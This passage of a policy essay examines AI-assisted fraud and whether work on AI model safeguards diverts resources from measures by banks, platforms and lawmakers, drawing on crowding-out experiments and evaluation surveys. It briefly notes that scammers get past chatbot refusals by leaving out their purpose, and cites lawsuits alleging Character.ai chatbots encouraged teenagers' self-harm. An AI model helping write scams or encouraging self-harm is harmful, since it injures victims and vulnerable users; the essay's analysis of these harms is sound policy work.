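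British banks want something similar. UK Finance complains that banks are the only companies that have to refund victims, although 66% of push payment cases start online and 17% through phone networks. The argument has merit, even though banks would benefit from sharing the cost, because a platform that sells a scammer an advert earns money from it and can remove it before anyone has paid. In one trial, a major platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts when it used information from banks.

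Platforms couldn't solve the problem alone, because cases that start online account for only 32% of losses. Cases that start with a phone call or text tend to involve larger losses and account for 28% of the total, and banks couldn't establish where another 24% began. Britain's payments regulator, the PSR, plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use, which would at least show which platforms have the most to fix.

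### What developers can add

An AI developer never sees the payment, so it can't intervene there as a bank can. It can do the most about the steps of a fraud that AI has made cheaper. The easiest improvement is to refuse requests that openly describe a fraud, which Meta AI failed to do in the test on older people. This wouldn't burden honest users, though a scammer can get around it by leaving out the purpose.

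Checking consent is more promising for voice cloning than for images. A company can ask the person whose voice it is to read a random sentence aloud, then compare the recording with the sample submitted for cloning. Criminals who had only YouTube clips, like those who targeted Arup, would struggle to pass this check. Yet when Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025, four had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. The check costs little and blocks few legitimate uses, apart from cloning the voice of someone who has died or can no longer speak. It won't stop anyone who runs an open-weight voice model.

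Developers can also ban scammers' accounts. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a chatbot service with more than 10,000 monthly users relied on Claude to help write messages for romance scams. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts used to translate and write messages for a romance and investment scam that appeared to operate from Cambodia. Neither company estimates how much money its bans saved. Many banned scammers probably switch to other tools, because a criminal business with hundreds of workers can easily use an open-weight model for translation.

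A ban is more useful when the developer shares what it has learned. OpenAI shared its findings on the Cambodian operation with Meta, which could then look for the same group on its own platforms, where the scammers were meeting their targets. Banks would also benefit from such tips. A scammer's chat history may contain the number of the account that the next victim is about to pay, and the bank that holds the account can freeze it once it has the number.

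Chatbots can also help the targets of scams. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. One scammer can contact thousands of people, so this doesn't show that the good outweighs the harm, but it suggests that chatbots can help in a way a bank's warning screen can't. Someone who is unsure about an investment can paste in the whole conversation and ask what looks wrong. Unfortunately, the people who most need this help are the least likely to seek it, since the 78% in the FBI's operation who didn't know they were being scammed would have seen no reason to ask.

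## Whether work on models takes resources from other measures

After Britain required banks to refund fraud victims, the banks spent more on preventing fraud. AI developers paid for their own efforts to ban scammers, and there is little reason to think that either effort took money from the other. Critics of work on AI models still often argue that it diverts resources from measures that would do more good.

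A related complaint became prominent in 2023, when *Nature* published an editorial against talk of existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or do comparable damage. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, quotes its call to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

### What diversion would mean

People who say that work on models diverts resources are usually making three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

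| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Society spends more on changing models than on other measures | A count of money or staff that includes banks, platforms, police and schools |
| Spending on models reduces spending on the other measures | A comparison with what people would otherwise have spent |
| The other measures would do more good | An estimate of the harm that the next pound would prevent in each place, and a way to move the pound |

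How much society spends on models does not determine how much it takes from other measures. If developers pay for safeguards with money they would otherwise have spent on advertising, society could spend far more on models than on all other measures without reducing spending on those measures. A law on models that costs little could still displace a lot of other work if it took up the only week a parliament had for AI.

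*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the complaint about talk of existential risk in a similar way and asks at each step whether the talk caused the supposed effect. One step is the claim that this talk increased investment in AI, but the success of ChatGPT may have increased investment, which then led more people to worry. Growth in research on models and neglect of other measures could also share a cause, such as the wealth of the companies that employ the researchers.

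### Where tests and papers go

The best-known counts cover safety evaluations, which are tests of what harm an AI system might do. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) collected the evaluations that they and their reviewers knew of by October 2023 and sorted them into three layers. Capability tests examine what a system produces, human interaction tests examine what happens when people use it, and systemic tests examine its effects on institutions, the economy or the environment. For dangerous biological information, a capability test might check whether a model can produce it, an interaction test might measure how hard it is for people to use, and a systemic test might model how the resulting hazard would spread.

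Capability tests made up 85.6% of evaluations, compared with 5.3% for human interaction and 9.1% for systemic impact, according to *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks* from CREST, a British centre for security research. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, searched more systematically, using academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' own documents. They found more than 200 evaluations published between 2018 and December 2023, most of which tested a model's outputs in isolation. Weidinger and colleagues think one reason for this is that developers mainly publish capability tests when they announce a new model.

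Both reviews included an evaluation only if someone had applied it to a generative AI system. Frontier Economics' study of bank refunds would not have qualified, although refunds affect AI-assisted fraud. The reviews therefore cover how people test AI, which is a small part of what society does about the harms. They also count a quick automated test and a year of fieldwork equally.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. They used an AI model to identify 1,178 papers about safety and reliability. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release.

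Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. They counted eight company papers on misinformation, spam or phishing and 53 from universities, after dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering.

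The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that these high-risk areas make up about 17% of the safety papers, which is still low but much less striking. The search for misinformation papers also didn't include the term "deepfake", so it could have missed relevant work. Publications are also a poor measure of what a company does, because a team that spends the year banning scammers may publish nothing.

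Developers' own reports contain little detail about social effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) scored the detail in these reports across seven areas. Ai2, AI21 Labs and Z.ai each scored zero for reporting on whether their models work worse for some groups of people, but at least 0.8 for reporting on sensitive content.

These counts are good evidence that AI researchers favour work on models. A similar count for society as a whole would need a rule about what to include. Suppose British banks spent an extra £50 million a year on fraud controls. Someone might count all of it, because the controls also stop fraud committed with AI. Someone else might count only 4.3%, or about £2 million, because that is the share of reported American losses that came from AI-related complaints. The choice of rule could decide whether work on models seems to get most of the money.

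### Whether one remedy weakens support for another

Most of the experiments on **crowding out**, in which one remedy reduces the money, attention or support given to another, concern climate policy. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) rely partly on experiments that Loewenstein ran with David Hagmann and Emily Ho. In the first, 70% of people supported a carbon tax when it was the only policy offered. Another group could also choose a **nudge**, a change that steers people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. The nudge signed households up for green electricity unless they opted out. Only 55% of this group supported the tax, even though people could choose both policies.

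Another experiment showed that a nudge reduced support for the tax only if it addressed the same problem. A green energy nudge reduced support from 45% to 26%, while a nudge about retirement savings left it at 44%. People with expertise were affected too. Among graduates of a public policy school, 76% supported the tax if asked about it first, and 59% if asked about the nudge first. But when Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein told people how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%, and the nudge remained about as popular as before.

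Other researchers have not found crowding out. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, asked 303 people in Iran and 308 students in Australia to rate ten climate policies. Some saw mostly lifestyle changes and others mostly government measures. A second experiment, with about 625 members of the Australian public, showed each person only one kind. The mix made no significant difference to people's support for government policies or to how far they held the government responsible.

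Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that differences in study design may explain the disagreement. *Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, found an effect, but its participants had to propose their own policies before answering some of the questions and may have copied the kind they had just read about. Chater and Loewenstein also cite a review of many studies, which found that environmentally friendly behaviour slightly reduced support for policies on average. Crowding out therefore seems to happen in some settings, but not reliably enough to assume it will happen in a new one.

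Like the green energy nudge, an announcement that a chatbot now refuses to write scam emails costs the public nothing. Because it also addresses the same problem as a refund rule, it could make the rule seem less necessary. Raimi (2022) offers guidelines for avoiding this in climate policy, such as telling people accurately how much a measure achieves and presenting it as a step towards a larger goal. A developer could follow this advice by publishing an estimate of how much fraud its refusals prevent. If the estimate were 4.5%, as in the invented example of a safeguard against fraud, few people would think the problem was solved.

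Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines about AI affect people's views of its risks. Across three studies, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw either no headlines or five headlines about one subject: catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People in every group rated these harms as more likely than catastrophe.

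One result did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The third study, with 4,800 people, found no such effect.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that a few alarming headlines don't stop people from worrying about harms that already happen. But a developer can respond to a present harm by changing a model, so the experiments don't show whether attention to models displaces attention to banks or platforms. The experiments also measured concern, which can stay constant while attention shifts. Ghasemi and colleagues cite a study which found that people stayed as worried about climate change during the Covid-19 pandemic, although the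 public and the media paid it less attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

### Fixing individuals and fixing systems

Chater and Loewenstein's argument about crowding out is part of a wider criticism of their own field, behavioural science. People using the **i-frame** look for the source of a social problem in how individuals think and behave, while those using the **s-frame** look for it in rules, norms and institutions. Gruesome pictures on cigarette packets are an i-frame remedy, and tobacco taxes are an s-frame one. Both men spent years working on i-frame remedies and now think this was a mistake, partly because the results were small. In 126 trials run by two American nudge units, the average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% in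 trials published in academic journals.

The i-frame doesn't correspond closely to work on models, nor the s-frame to work on society. A change to a widely used model applies to all its users and, like a tax, doesn't depend on anyone's willpower. Advice to hang up and call back on a known number is a societal measure, but it relies entirely on individuals. The climate experiments are therefore most relevant to AI when somebody urges the public to be careful while lawmakers are considering duties on companies.

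One of Chater and Loewenstein's arguments does apply to models. Researchers can easily send two versions of a tax letter to randomly chosen people, but they can rarely give some people a different tax system. If policymakers insist on randomised trials, they will therefore tend to choose small fixes. Safeguards on models are also easier to test. OpenAI could measure how often Astra refused harmful requests before releasing it, whereas Frontier Economics still couldn't tell how much fraud the refund rule had prevented a year after the rule began. A funder who wants a clear number may therefore choose the safeguard, although a refusal rate doesn't measure harm prevented.

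Critics object to such a sharp line between individuals and systems. Ghasemi and colleagues point out that many policies contain elements of both, and that the division may lead people to think they must give up one kind of policy to support the other. Systemic policies also need individuals to cooperate. The British refund rule, for instance, helps only people who make a claim. Chater and Loewenstein accept that the two kinds of remedy can work together, and that systemic policies sometimes fail or backfire.

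### Budgets that can and can't move

A developer's safety team cannot run a bank's fraud controls, because it does not see the payments. If OpenAI stopped training its models to refuse, it would probably spend the money on other work at OpenAI, and Arup's bank would be no better protected. Google DeepMind (2023) divides responsibility for safety testing in a similar way, with developers mainly responsible for testing capabilities, companies that build applications for testing how people interact with them, and outside organisations for studying the wider effects.

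A developer could move engineers from work on refusals to account monitoring, consent checks for voice cloning or tips to banks. It is more useful to compare refusals with these alternatives than with a payment delay, which the developer can't impose.

Some resources can go to either kind of measure:

- **Legislative time.** A committee that spends a month on rules for frontier models has a month less for platforms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned against letting exaggerated fears about human existence distract policymakers from nearer problems.
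- **Regulators' staff.** The few officials who understand AI can examine a developer's safety framework or investigate how quickly platforms remove fake nudes, but they can't do both in the same week.
- **Philanthropy.** A foundation can pay for research on refusals or for lawyers who help victims of deepfakes.
- **Press attention.** A newspaper has only one front page, although interest in one AI problem can also lead readers to another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, expects such worries to reinforce each other more often than they compete.

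The best use of these resources depends on which is scarce. Chater and Loewenstein quote the economist Jason Furman, who warned that a policy with a high ratio of benefits to costs may still not be worth pursuing if it takes policymakers' time from one with larger total benefits. In the invented fraud example, the safeguard cost $1 million and prevented $4.5 million in losses, while the payment check cost $20 million and prevented $30 million. A foundation with $1 million to spend should choose the safeguard, since it prevents three times as much loss per dollar, but a parliament with time for only one bill should choose the payment check, which leaves society $10 million better off, compared with $3.5 million for the safeguard.

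Philanthropic money also depends on what funders think AI safety is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field's boundaries influence research priorities and determine whose concerns policymakers hear. They would include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and judge each effort on its merits. This definition would bring in work on bias, misinformation and privacy that some safety researchers treat as marginal, but it might leave out a payment delay designed to prevent fraud in general. A foundation with an "AI safety" budget could miss the measure that would prevent the most AI-assisted fraud because nobody had described it as a response to AI.

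### Diversion away from developers

Calls for society to adapt can also take pressure off the companies that make AI. Chater and Loewenstein argue that corporations in other industries have deflected pressure this way for decades, by promoting individual fixes that don't threaten their business and lobbying against regulation that would. Ghasemi and colleagues doubt that individual fixes generally weaken support for systemic ones, but they too criticise campaigns that emphasise personal carbon footprints and play down companies' responsibility.

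An AI company could do something similar by paying for lessons on spotting cloned voices while opposing a law that would require it to check the speaker's consent. The lessons would probably achieve little, since people are poor at recognising cloned voices, but they might still give lawmakers a reason to wait to see whether the public adapts. Narayanan and Kapoor count the lack of costs for AI companies as an advantage of resilience, but it also makes resilience an easy policy for those companies to support.

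Blaming misusers can also draw attention away from products that do harm when people use them as intended. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' occasional risk disclosures focused almost entirely on malicious use and ignored commercial uses that could be just as harmful. They cite lawsuits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. The police had no criminal to pursue in these cases, and teaching teenagers about AI would not have changed the chatbots' design. Researchers had neglected this harm too, since none of the papers Strauss and colleagues counted covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

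Saeri and colleagues attribute such problems to misaligned incentives, because the developers and regulators whom their experts held most responsible are not the people most vulnerable to the risks. Advice to be more careful adds to the burden on the people already most exposed.

A company's support for media literacy isn't enough to show that such programmes delay regulation, because the company might have defeated the regulation anyway. Better evidence would be a bill whose sponsors dropped or postponed a duty on developers after its opponents offered a literacy programme in return. Lawmakers who want both the programme and the duty can put them in the same bill, with a fixed date for the duty to begin, so that the programme can't replace it.
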